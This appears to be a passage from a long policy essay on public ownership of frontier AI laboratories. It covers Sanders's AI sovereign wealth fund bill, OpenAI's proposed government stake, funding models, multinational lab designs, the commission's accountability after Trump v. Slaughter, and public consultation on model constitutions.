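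Trump's later comments are less reassuring for investors. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he said he should have asked for a larger stake in Intel. He did not take one, but the theory of expropriation risk describes this situation, in which a leader sees an investment succeed and regrets not taking more.

OpenAI's funding round in November 2026 first closed at $11 billion, though the company had wanted at least $30 billion. This shortfall looks at first like evidence for the other side. The valuation was also below the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had reportedly sought, or $1.5 trillion according to two investors cited in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. At the start of December, the company was still struggling to reach a reduced target of $20 billion, and some advisers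 had noticed an unprecedented lack of interest among wealthy private clients, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

The reported reasons for this included worries about spending on data centres, a fall in AI stocks, and obstacles to new data centres after the midterm elections. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) adds a more basic reason. OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss, including pay in shares, was more than twenty times Anthropic's, and some investors doubted that the two companies should have similar valuations. Mint reports that stock-market investors were also weighing tighter regulation, the closest any of these accounts comes to political risk. None of the reported reasons was public ownership.

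The fall in OpenAI's price from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion can't by itself show how much investors feared a levy, because a great deal else had changed. If nothing else had, a 21% chance of a 50% levy would produce a fall of that size, about 11%. The lower price was still 47% above the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March, before Sanders introduced his bill. Investors probably thought a large levy unlikely, with good reason while Trump was in the White House. How they would price a bill that was close to passing is unknown.

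### Lobbying, and the appeal of a small stake

The industry has spent heavily on politics, so far mostly to influence regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light rules for AI. That sum gives an idea of the money that would be available to fight public ownership, although the network began ten months before Sanders's bill and so can't count as resistance to public ownership itself. Andreessen Horowitz was also expected to join OpenAI's November funding round, which would give it shares of its own to defend.

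OpenAI has lobbied in the opposite direction on ownership. In April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund that would hold assets tied to the growth of AI, and Altman discussed the 5% plan with Trump, two members of his cabinet and Sanders. Avcioglu describes the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure in Washington. A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $62.5 billion in November, so shareholders would need to expect something in return for giving it away.

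Avoiding a larger levy would be the most valuable benefit to shareholders. If they see a 20% chance that the state will take half of the company, they expect to lose 10% of its value. Giving up 5% would halve that expected loss if it removed the threat. If it only cut the chance to 10%, they would roughly break even. Offering 5% is therefore sensible insurance for shareholders who take Sanders's bill seriously and believe that the public would be satisfied with that share. That belief is questionable because 5% would support only a tiny payment to each citizen. A fund that already held some shares could also make it easier for a later government to demand more.

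Investors might also get lighter regulation in return for giving the government a stake. In the weeks before the plan became public, the government had held up the release of one of OpenAI's models and restricted Anthropic's. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that such a stake raises questions about regulatory conflicts. The federal government already takes 21% of a profitable company's taxable income, so a 5% stake would change the government's interests most when the company makes losses and pays no tax on profits. Officials could see how their decisions affected the value of the government's shares.

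The stake might also make lenders expect the government to rescue the company if it got into trouble. The government would not be obliged to do so, but a minister who let the company fail would have to explain the loss of the public's shares. That expectation could be valuable to OpenAI, which plans to borrow and had no rating from the main credit agencies at the start of December. If it lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point, OpenAI would save $1 billion a year. Those savings would take decades to cover the value of the shares, so cheaper debt can't be the main reason for the offer.

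A non-voting stake would cost the founders only a little income, and if every leading company gave the same 5%, none would fall behind its rivals. But the companies would not gain equally. OpenAI depends on new investors and would benefit most from political goodwill. Google and Meta can pay for their AI from advertising and are much less likely to need a rescue. They would also have to give up 5% of their search and social media businesses, unless the government agreed to take shares only in their AI divisions.

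## Whether anyone but governments could pay for it and own it

If private investors want a high return or a say in the company, a public laboratory seems to need a government behind it. The argument has four steps:

1. A leading public laboratory costs tens of billions of dollars a year.
2. Whoever pays for it must accept a high risk of losing the money, and cannot expect a market return or private control in exchange.
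3. Only governments can find so much money on such terms.
4. So only governments can pay for the laboratory, and only they can own it.

The first premise holds for a leading laboratory. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) considers how "middle powers" such as Canada, Germany and Japan could build one together, and estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on chips and data centres, $65 billion on staff, and $80 billion on keeping voters content through energy subsidies, dividends and payments to places that host data centres. Leicht warns that his chip figures may be far off. But the leading laboratory's budget starts at $33 billion a year and would similarly total about $430 billion over four years if its research compute doubled every year.

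A laboratory that follows the frontier costs about $2.1 billion a year, which many more organisations could afford. Leicht doubts that it is worth having, because a follower could not copy the best US models if the United States withheld them, and importing would be cheaper if it kept selling access. This leaves out the case in which access is open today but might close at short notice. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, and foreign customers lost it without warning. A follower would be fairly cheap insurance against such a loss.

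The second premise conflates returns with control. Investors have put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic even though a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's board and a trust elects most of Anthropic's. They gave up a good deal of control but still expect to make money. A public body could therefore control a laboratory that private investors paid for, as long as the laboratory sold its services at a profit. But the public body could not promise investors a market return if it intended the laboratory to serve schools at a loss or keep a dangerous model off the market.

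The third premise is about what governments can do, but they have not always wanted to act. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that OpenAI had asked the public sector for money before turning to investors, but "there was no interest".

The conclusion also assumes that whoever pays for a laboratory must own it, which a new European laboratory contradicts. On December 2, 2026, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. A consortium of states will be the nonprofit laboratory's shareholder. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The states are considering adding 100 million chip-hours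 a year. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Companies will help pay for a government-owned laboratory at this scale. But 100 million chip-hours is less than 1% of what the leading laboratory would use for research, and nobody has shown that companies would contribute a hundred times more.

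### Donors and nonprofit owners

Several kinds of private body might pay for a laboratory or own it on the public's behalf:

| Body | Money | Main legal duty | What it could fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| American charitable foundations | About $110 billion in grants in 2024, for all causes | To spend on charitable purposes | A follower |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares worth about $130 billion in October 2025 | To pursue its mission | A leader, for two or three years |
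| Purpose trusts | Usually little beyond the company they hold | To pursue the purpose in the trust deed | Neither, unless the company makes a profit |
| Pension funds | More than $60 trillion in rich countries | To earn returns for savers | Either, if it pays a return |
| Cooperatives | Whatever members put in | To serve members | A follower |
| American universities | $30 billion spent from endowments in 2024 | To teach and do research, within donors' conditions | A follower, as a group |

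The Gates Foundation, one of the richest foundations, spends about $9 billion a year, mostly on health and poverty. A leading laboratory would cost more than three times that. American law also makes it easier for a private foundation to fund a nonprofit laboratory than to buy a commercial one, because such a foundation generally may not hold more than a fifth of a company's voting shares.

The best example of a philanthropic laboratory is Ai2 in Seattle, which Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It publishes its OLMo language models together with their training data and code, which very few companies do. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years, nearly half of it government money. The leading laboratory would spend that total in about 40 hours. Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI, began in February 2025 with $400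 million from governments, foundations and companies. It hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, which would cover about a quarter of a follower's budget.

The AI boom may create richer donors. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and at the price of the November share sale every 1% of the company is worth $15 billion. A single gift of that size could pay for a follower for seven years. But the co-founders might not want to fund a competitor to their own company, and the money would shrink if AI shares fell. The donors would also choose the board, which would probably choose its own successors. Even if the laboratory were entirely public-spirited, voters would have no way to change its direction.

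The OpenAI Foundation is the private body that comes closest to being able to afford to lead. If it could sell its whole stake at the October 2025 value, the money would last into the third year of a budget that grew with frontier spending. But selling so many shares would push the price down, and the foundation has promised its first $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI. The buyers would be private investors, so the money would still depend on their belief that OpenAI will be profitable.

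The OpenAI Foundation matters more as an owner than as a funder, because it appoints OpenAI's whole board while others supply nearly all the capital. It has a legal duty to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take it to court if it neglects that duty. Both are elected, but they enforce the foundation's duties and don't set its goals. The failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 also showed that a nonprofit's formal power may give it little control when staff can leave.

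Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no claim on the company's earnings, so it could never finance a laboratory. Its trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no say in who is chosen. *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's guide to democratising AI companies, calls the trust a promising early step whose resistance to shareholder pressure is unproven.

### Trusts, savers, customers and universities

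Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* proposes purpose trusts as an alternative to Sanders's fund, partly because a large public stake might serve the rich as long as they dominate American politics. A purpose trust holds a company permanently for a stated aim, with no owner who could sell it. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all the voting shares to such a trust. Different trusts could own different laboratories, one pursuing medicine and another education, without agreeing on a single public purpose. A trust could also hold just a golden share, which would let it stop the company from violating its mission.

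But Patagonia was profitable when the trust took over. The Collective Intelligence Project notes that a company owned by a trust usually needs positive cash flow before it can borrow or raise outside capital, and that investors are still wary of the structure. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls a profitable company, which an AI trust would lack. It holds over three quarters of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk with little more than a quarter of the shares, and in 2024 it paid for most of Gefion, a Danish AI supercomputer with about 1,500 Nvidia chips. Trusts therefore look better suited to owning a successful laboratory than to starting one.

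Pension funds have plenty of money, but the law limits how they can use it. American law requires the trustees of a company pension plan to act solely in the interest of its members, and Canadian law requires the country's public pension fund to maximise returns without undue risk of loss. A trustee who paid for a free chatbot could be taken to court, even if most of the savers liked it.

That does not stop pension funds from taking risks. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan was among the investors when Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025. Three years earlier, the plan had lost its entire $95 million investment in FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange. The loss was about 0.05% of the fund, so no teacher's pension was in danger. Paying for a leading laboratory would put a much larger share of a fund's money into one investment. Canada's public fund, which has more than $500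 billion, would have to spend about 6% of its assets every year to support one by itself. Many funds could share the cost, but they would all want a return, and their savers would have no more say over the laboratory than Ontario's teachers have over Anthropic.

Customers could own an AI developer together, as a cooperative. Visa began as a cooperative. Its founder, Dee Hock, persuaded Bank of America to turn its credit card into a separate company owned by the banks that used it, since rival banks would not have trusted a system that belonged to one of them. The Associated Press, another of Collective Intelligence Project's examples, belongs to news organisations. Businesses that worry about depending on OpenAI or Anthropic could do something similar. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year. If that many businesses joined, each would pay about $176,000 a year for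 a follower. The $2.8 million a year each would pay for a leader is probably too much for most of them.

ChatGPT's billion or so users could in theory cover the leader's budget by paying $33 a year each, but only about 8.5% of them pay for the service now. If only they contributed, each would owe almost $390 a year, not counting the cost of answering questions at that scale. Members would also have to pay before the cooperative had a model to offer. A cooperative of users would be the most democratic private owner, at least for its members, while a cooperative of businesses would answer to businesses.

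Lauri Lovén, a computer scientist at the University of Oulu, argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) that cooperatives which share out public computing move control over access from capital markets to whoever writes the allocation rules. This problem would remain even if the members found the money. A member with one vote in a thousand may find those rules as hard to influence as a company's strategy.

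Universities are the least likely to lead. All American university endowments together paid out less in 2024 than the leader would cost in its first year, and donors have tied much of that money to scholarships, professorships and buildings. A group of universities could run a follower. Swiss universities have done this on a small scale with Apertus, but the Swiss government paid for most of it.

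The third premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Nobody except governments seems both able and willing to cover a leading laboratory's losses for years without a return, though donors, customers or universities might be able to fund a laboratory that trails the leaders. A trust or nonprofit could hold the voting rights while governments or investors paid, but the public would then have to rely on people it had not chosen.

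### State investors

Government money does not always bring public ownership in any useful sense. Abu Dhabi set up MGX, a state-backed AI investment company, in March 2024, and it has since bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Kalash counts such investment by Gulf states as one sign that AI is already being nationalised. The Gulf's state funds manage more than $4 trillion, so they could afford their own leading laboratory if they could get the chips and researchers.

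MGX invests for returns like the others, and its stakes do not change who controls the laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a July 2025 memo obtained by Wired that the company would seek purely financial investment from the Gulf and did not want the investors to gain leverage over it. Even if MGX had bought enough votes to direct a laboratory, the laboratory would have been under state control but not democratic control, because the people of Abu Dhabi cannot remove the rulers who direct the fund.

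Democratic governments are beginning to copy the method. The European Commission is working on a technology sovereignty fund that could buy stakes in AI, chip and satellite companies, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). The Commission has a better claim than MGX to act for the public, because an elected parliament can dismiss it. But a small minority stake would give it hardly more influence over a laboratory than MGX has.

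### How governments have shared big projects

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own. Together, middle powers are rich enough to do so. The ten countries that Tan and colleagues name as possible members of a joint laboratory have a combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion, and the leader's first-year budget would be about 0.13% of that. Leicht's estimate of $125 billion a year would be 0.5%, a slightly larger share of GDP than the United States spent on the Apollo programme at its peak.

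Supporters of a joint laboratory usually point to three precedents, which shared things out quite differently:

| Project | Who paid | Who voted | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, particle physics, 1954 | States, by national income | States, one vote each | A central staff near Geneva, with universities building much of the equipment |
| Intelsat, satellites, 1964 | Members, largely by their use of the satellites | Members, by investment, up to a limit of 40% from 1973 | The best bidders, mostly American companies |
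| Airbus, aircraft, 1970 | Partner companies, with government loans | Partner companies, by their shares | Each country's company, with its own parts of the aircraft |

Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget and has one of 25 votes. It accepts this because CERN's results are open to everybody and have little military use. Belfield thinks frontier AI is too valuable to armies and spies to be shared that openly. CERN's yearly budget is also only about 1.4 billion Swiss francs, less than a follower would need, so it is poor evidence that states would pool $33 billion.

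Intelsat's voting system is a more useful model for AI because the organization started with one dominant member. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, initially held 61%. As other countries used the satellites more, their shares and votes grew, and by the 1980s the American share had fallen to about a quarter. From 1973, important decisions normally needed two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four members. The United States gave up control gradually under a rule it had agreed to in advance, which was easier than negotiating each step. But a frontier model might give the dominant member a lasting lead over its partners, which Intelsat's satellites did not give the United States.

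The governments behind Airbus took on risk that the companies would not. They lent money to develop each aircraft and were repaid from its sales, so they lost money if it sold badly. Germany had recovered only about a third of its €942 million loan for the A380 when Airbus cancelled the aircraft in 2019. France, Germany and Spain now own about a quarter of Airbus, and private shareholders own most of the rest. Leicht proposes a variant of this arrangement in which the governments keep a larger share. They would own the laboratory outright at first, sell part of it later, and lose their stake if they pulled out too early.

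### An Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues want the middle powers to merge their existing projects into a "Public AI Company". Each country would choose at least one national body to take part, which could be a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center or a private company such as France's Mistral. The bodies would share computing power, train the main models together and sell them under one brand. Each body would then adapt the models to its country's language and laws and run them there, much as different national airlines buy and fly Airbus aircraft.

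Airbus could give Germany much of the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail because aircraft are built in parts. A model's main training run is much harder to divide. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Countries could still divide the work of collecting data, testing and adapting the model, and running it once it is finished. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also proposes that member countries pool the expensive first stage of training.

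Tan and colleagues reject permanent national quotas for contributions, because politicians would use them to protect weak companies. That makes engineering sense, but it removes one reason governments stayed loyal to Airbus, a factory at home that ministers could visit. They also don't settle how votes would be allocated. The company might be a merger, a loose federation or a cooperative like the early Visa. If private companies joined as owners, it would be only partly public, and a member such as Mistral would have its own investors to satisfy.

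They would start with ten people, three months and about $150,000 of computing, using existing open models. This would be a cheap and useful test of whether the laboratories can work together, but it would not show whether ten parliaments would keep paying once the bill reached billions.

Leicht expects the United States to pressure such a project by restricting chip exports or by offering one member a better deal to leave. He would therefore begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would take the risk. Member countries would commit most of their money, staff and sites in advance, in a form they could not take back. However, he says that none of this will happen in the real world.

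### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield's partnership would avoid American pressure because the United States would lead it. Allies would contribute money, researchers, energy and their hold over the chip supply chain through companies including the Netherlands' ASML and Taiwan's TSMC. The leading AI companies would take part and make a profit, so this too would mix public and private ownership. Several treasuries would share the debt, and lenders might charge less for several moderate loans than for one enormous one.

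He describes three ways to vote: by consensus, with one vote per state, or as at the International Monetary Fund, where each member has some basic votes and gets more for paying more. Suppose six countries share the leader's first-year budget of $33 billion. In the last column, they divide 30% of the votes equally and the other 70% by contribution:

| Country | Yearly payment | One state, one vote | Votes by payment | Mixed votes |
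|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $16.5 billion | 17% | 50% | 40% |
| Japan | $5 billion | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| Germany | $5 billion | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| Britain | $3 billion | 17% | 9% | 11% |
| France | $2.5 billion | 17% | 8% | 10% |
| Canada | $1 billion | 17% | 3% | 7% |

With one vote each, Japan, Britain, France and Canada could decide how to spend everyone's money while paying barely a third of it. If votes follow payments, the United States can block anything and needs only Canada's support to pass anything. Under the mixed system, the five allies can overrule the United States if half the votes are enough. If decisions need two thirds, the United States keeps a veto but has to persuade at least two allies, which is probably the fairest result in the table. The International Monetary Fund itself gives small members much less weight. Basic votes make up only about 5.5% of its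 total, and the United States, with about a sixth of the votes, can block major decisions, which need an 85% majority.

Belfield doubts that the US government would accept any of these systems, since each could lead to deadlock or defeat. He thinks it would more likely inform and consult its partners and then decide alone, roughly as it does with the F-35 fighter. Partners that pay more for the F-35 get earlier access and more of the contracts. In the example, Germany would be paying $5 billion a year to be consulted. It could threaten to leave, or to join a rival project without the United States. That threat would be more credible from Europe than from Japan, which depends on the United States for its defence.

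### The rest of the world

Most of the world's people live outside all of these partnerships, and the economist Cecilia Rikap objects to national ownership for this reason. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues, "The public built AI — we should own it", but that public includes Brazilians, Nigerians and Indians. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* reports Rikap's view that an American takeover would fall into a "nationalist trap" and do a further injustice to people abroad whose data also power the models. She wants international democratic control and new public institutions instead.

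Her objection is hardest to answer for those who, like Sanders, justify public ownership by the shared origin of the models. If his fund paid everyone in the world, its promised $350 billion a year would come to about $43 a person instead of about $1,000 for each American. It is also unclear how to measure each country's contribution. More than two fifths of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, are in English, so payments in proportion to data would go largely to rich countries. Equal payments per person would be simpler and would help poor countries far more, but they would have little to do with who wrote the training data.

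American state ownership of OpenAI might leave foreigners worse off, although people who favour public ownership because they worry about concentrated power or reckless racing can reply that foreigners have no say over the company now. A company wants foreign customers, whereas a government may be willing to lose them for security, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed even without public ownership. Owning the laboratory would make it easier for the government to cut them off.

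International control would also be hard to make democratic. If every state had one vote, Tuvalu would have as much say as India, and unelected governments would hold many of the votes. Votes by population would give India and China more than a third of the total. Limiting membership to democracies would leave out billions of people who contributed data and will have to live with the results. A national owner could meet part of Rikap's objection by releasing the weights of its safer models or setting aside some of its income for other countries, but those countries would still depend on a government that their citizens cannot vote out.

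## How public ownership could be made democratic

Citizens who can vote a government out may still have little say over a laboratory it owns. The Jacobin essay that reports Rikap's view argues that it is close to fantasy to assume a state-owned laboratory would carry out the popular will. How much say citizens have depends on the people and institutions between them and the model.

### From voters to the model

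Suppose Congress owned a laboratory through a commission. Citizens would elect Congress, which would help choose the commissioners. The commissioners would appoint directors, the directors would hire managers, and the managers would train the model. If each of these five steps passed on 90% of what the previous group wanted, 59% of what citizens wanted would reach the model (0.9^5). At 80% per step, only a third would. These percentages are invented, and a good commission could correct some earlier mistakes, but a fair election is not enough when losses can accumulate across the steps.

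In an election, voters express their views on hundreds of issues through one choice between candidates. An American who voted in November 2026 could not use that vote to tell Congress how long a laboratory should test its models. Congress then has to put what it wants into a law, and a law meant to last for years will be vague. Congress usually controls an agency through its yearly budget, but under Sanders's bill the commission would pay its costs out of the fund it manages. That would protect the commission from political pressure, including pressure from Congress.

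The commission's votes would give it only limited control over the company. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and new shares, but not on training runs or releases. Commissioners who wanted to delay a model would have to work through directors, who meet only occasionally and get most of their information from managers.

Managers lose some control at the last step, because training changes a model's behaviour but does not guarantee that the model will follow a rule, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

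Officials can also bypass the chain. A president who can dismiss the commissioners or take a large contract away from the laboratory can influence its decisions without winning a board vote.

### Five tests

Five questions help to compare ways of organising a public laboratory: who sets its goals, who can remove its managers, who sees inside information, who can stop a training run or a release, and who speaks for outsiders affected by its decisions.

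| | Goals | Removing managers | Inside information | Stopping a run or release | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department under the executive | President, within laws and budgets | President | President's appointees; Congress if it asks | President at once; Congress by cutting funds | Nobody in particular |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Department, through the contract | Contractor, or the department by ending the contract | Contractor and department | Contractor or department | Nobody in particular |
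| Sanders's seven-member commission | Congress sets five goals; the commission interprets them | Company boards, on which the commission has about half the votes | The commission's directors | A board majority, which the commission lacks on its own | Seats for labour, privacy and public safety; none for foreigners |
| Public trust | The trust deed | Trustees, through the board they choose | Trustees, as far as the deed allows | Trustees, if the deed gives them a veto | Trustees, as they see fit |
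| Board with worker and citizen seats | The board | Board majority | All directors, in confidence | Board majority | The citizen members |

A government department has the shortest chain of accountability to voters. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (2024), Nathan Sanders, Schneier and Eisen proposed that a federal agency, modelled on the one that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme, should provide a public option for AI. Political oversight would then cover decisions that companies now make alone, such as which data to use and whose interests come first when developers try to prevent harm. The three also wrote that such a technology cannot be "uprooted and replanted every four to eight years". A department offers little protection against that, because a new president could replace its head on the first day.

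Where a contractor runs the laboratory, the department's strongest sanction is to replace the contractor, which can take a long time. The University of California managed Los Alamos by itself from 1943 until 2006. After years of security and safety problems, the Department of Energy then gave the contract to a new company that the university partly owned.

Of the five, a trust is the hardest for a president to take control of, but it would also be the hardest for voters to correct if its trustees chose their own successors, as Anthropic's do.

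German law offers a model for worker seats. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives fill half of the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who has an extra vote in a tie. The Collective Intelligence Project credits this system with more long-term investment. It also describes Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees shares with ten times the normal votes. It warns that AI lab staff may not act in the public interest when a few of them could become very rich. At Anthropic, where nearly all the staff hold more than $1 million in shares, worker directors would have much the same financial interests as investors. They would also represent only the people who build the models, leaving out the clerks and translators whom the models may replace.

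Citizen seats would fill part of that gap. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests giving a board seat to a rotating council of experts and members of the public, and points to a permanent citizens' council in Belgium's German-speaking region. There, 24 residents drawn by lot choose topics for larger citizens' assemblies. The regional parliament has to respond to the assemblies' recommendations but can reject them. One citizen on a company board of nine or ten would similarly have a right to be heard but only one vote.

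### Sanders's commission

The most detailed design so far is the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, which would vote the public's half of the shares. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders says that the president would choose the commissioners from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress", and that Americans must be able to slow AI down.

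The bill in the U.S. Senate is less bipartisan than that. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats: the chair, a representative of labour, an expert on AI, and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would write the lists for three: the vice-chair, an experienced fund manager, and an expert on privacy. The minority leaders would write none, although for five of the seats the majority would have to consult the senior minority member of a committee, whose advice it could ignore. The 2016 law that set up a financial oversight board for Puerto Rico also used lists from Congress, but let the minority leaders write some of them.

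No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but a majority party could fill the other three seats with independents who shared its views. The bill gives every commissioner a five-year term and does not stagger the first appointments, so one Congress might choose nearly the whole commission and a later one might have to wait years for a vacancy. The bill also sets no minimum length for the lists leaders send the president, so a leader could send a single name. A court might well object to that, since the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate.

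The bill would require the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but it does not rank these goals. Suppose a laboratory has built an agent that can do the work of a million customer-service clerks. Releasing it would help the company's finances but hurt the clerks, while holding it back would protect them for a while but might let a rival take the market. The commissioners could defend either decision, so voters would find it hard to say that the commissioners had failed.

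The goal of fair competition also makes it harder to slow AI down. The commission may not use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies, even unintentionally. It would probably break this rule if it persuaded every laboratory to postpone a dangerous type of training, but if it slowed only one, the others would move ahead. American Action Forum, by contrast, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when directors with the same mandate sit on the boards of all the competitors, an arrangement that antitrust law normally forbids for individuals. Both criticisms are fair, though a statute allowing supervised pauses would remove the conflict between fair competition and slowing AI down.

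The commission's directors could pursue the five goals even at the company's expense, and neither they nor a board that followed them could be sued for it. That is necessary if directors are to put safety before profit. However, it removes shareholders' main way of holding directors to account and gives citizens no equivalent.

The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and report to the public once a year on what its directors had done. But the reports would leave out information that could move the share price, which could well include the discovery that an unreleased model is dangerous. The commission might also struggle to understand what its directors told it, because its staff's pay would be capped slightly below the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

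Under strict conflict-of-interest rules, commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or join one for five years afterwards. These rules would protect well against capture by the companies, but not against capture by the White House.

### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The bill protected commissioners from the White House by allowing the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* struck down the same protection for the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.

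According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling probably affects dozens of other commissions, but only if they exercise executive power. The Court did not fully define that power, but its examples included writing rules that bind private parties, deciding cases about them and suing them in the government's name.

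A president could probably dismiss the members of Sanders's commission at will. Its defenders could argue that the Supreme Court's ruling does not apply because the commission would exercise no executive power and would vote shares under company law, as a pension fund does. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts accepts that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power, but his examples are the courts and the Federal Reserve. The commission would sit inside the Treasury and use public property to change how private companies behave, with legal powers that no ordinary shareholder has. On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection from dismissal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission could hardly claim.

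The Supreme Court majority saw the president's expanded dismissal powers as good for democracy. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts's argument that officials answer to the people only if they answer to the president whom the people elected. This argument has some force against designs such as a self-perpetuating trust. But voters judge a president only every four years, on everything at once, and a second-term president can't run for re-election.

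Congress could still require a quorum of commissioners, or a supermajority for important decisions, two options that the Congressional Research Service discusses. If five of the seven had to agree, the largest party would need at least one vote from outside the party. But the president could dismiss the three who disagreed and leave their seats empty. If five votes were still necessary, the remaining four could not make those decisions. The president could thus prevent the commission from using the public's shares without gaining control of them, which would leave the private shareholders in charge.

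After a dismissal, the president would still have to choose replacements from the leaders' lists and get the Senate to confirm them. This would be a real obstacle in 2027, with Democrats in control of Congress, but almost no obstacle if the majority supported the president. A later Congress that regretted giving the commission so much power would struggle to take it back, because the president could veto the repeal. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, noted this problem for existing agencies.

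### Asking the public

Some developers have asked people directly how a model should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, then learns from the results. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, sex, income and region, to write such a list using Polis, an online tool in which people post short statements and vote on one another's but cannot reply. The participants posted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Four of the researchers then turned the statements with broad support into principles. The resulting list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own constitution, and put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities.

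The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two models did about equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, including age, race and disability.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the result but warns that the method is a kind of majority rule, which may leave minorities with principles they reject. The average statement also received only about 34 votes, which gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Polis tends to show promising statements to more people, so the successful ones probably received more votes. The method's effect on model behaviour is also uncertain. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had checked whether a model trained this way followed each principle. In its own tests, models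 were better at following principles that forbid something than principles that ask for something.

Later consultations followed a similar pattern. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people from 19 countries to judge its models' answers and had compared their views with its published rules. The views mostly matched the rules, and where they differed, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others. Anthropic had done about as much in March 2024, when it added one principle from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3.

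Taiwan's "alignment assemblies", which the government organised with the Collective Intelligence Project, had more effect. Sanders and colleagues quote the digital minister, Audrey Tang, as saying that the people should decide how AI behaves. In March 2024 her ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of those who replied to discuss online fraud in small groups. That July, the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify their advertisers. But the assembly influenced a law about advertising, not the training of a model, and it had this influence because the government and legislature agreed with it.

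Consultation lets people give their views, but the organiser still makes the decision. The organiser also chooses the topic, knows more than the participants and can ignore their answers, and the participants cannot dismiss anyone. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites research that placed participatory AI projects on a "ladder" of participation and found most of them on the lower rungs, where developers inform or consult people without sharing power. Another study it cites found that developers usually consult people after making the main design decisions. Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that communities can take part in training the largest models, because of the money and scale involved, and focus on systems that others build on top of those models.

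A public laboratory could remove money as a barrier, since the public would already own it. It could also make consultation binding. For example, Congress might let a randomly chosen jury delay a release for 30 days while legislators considered it. This would give the jurors a small amount of control, but they would also need to see the test results, which the laboratory might want to keep secret.

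### The government as owner, regulator and customer

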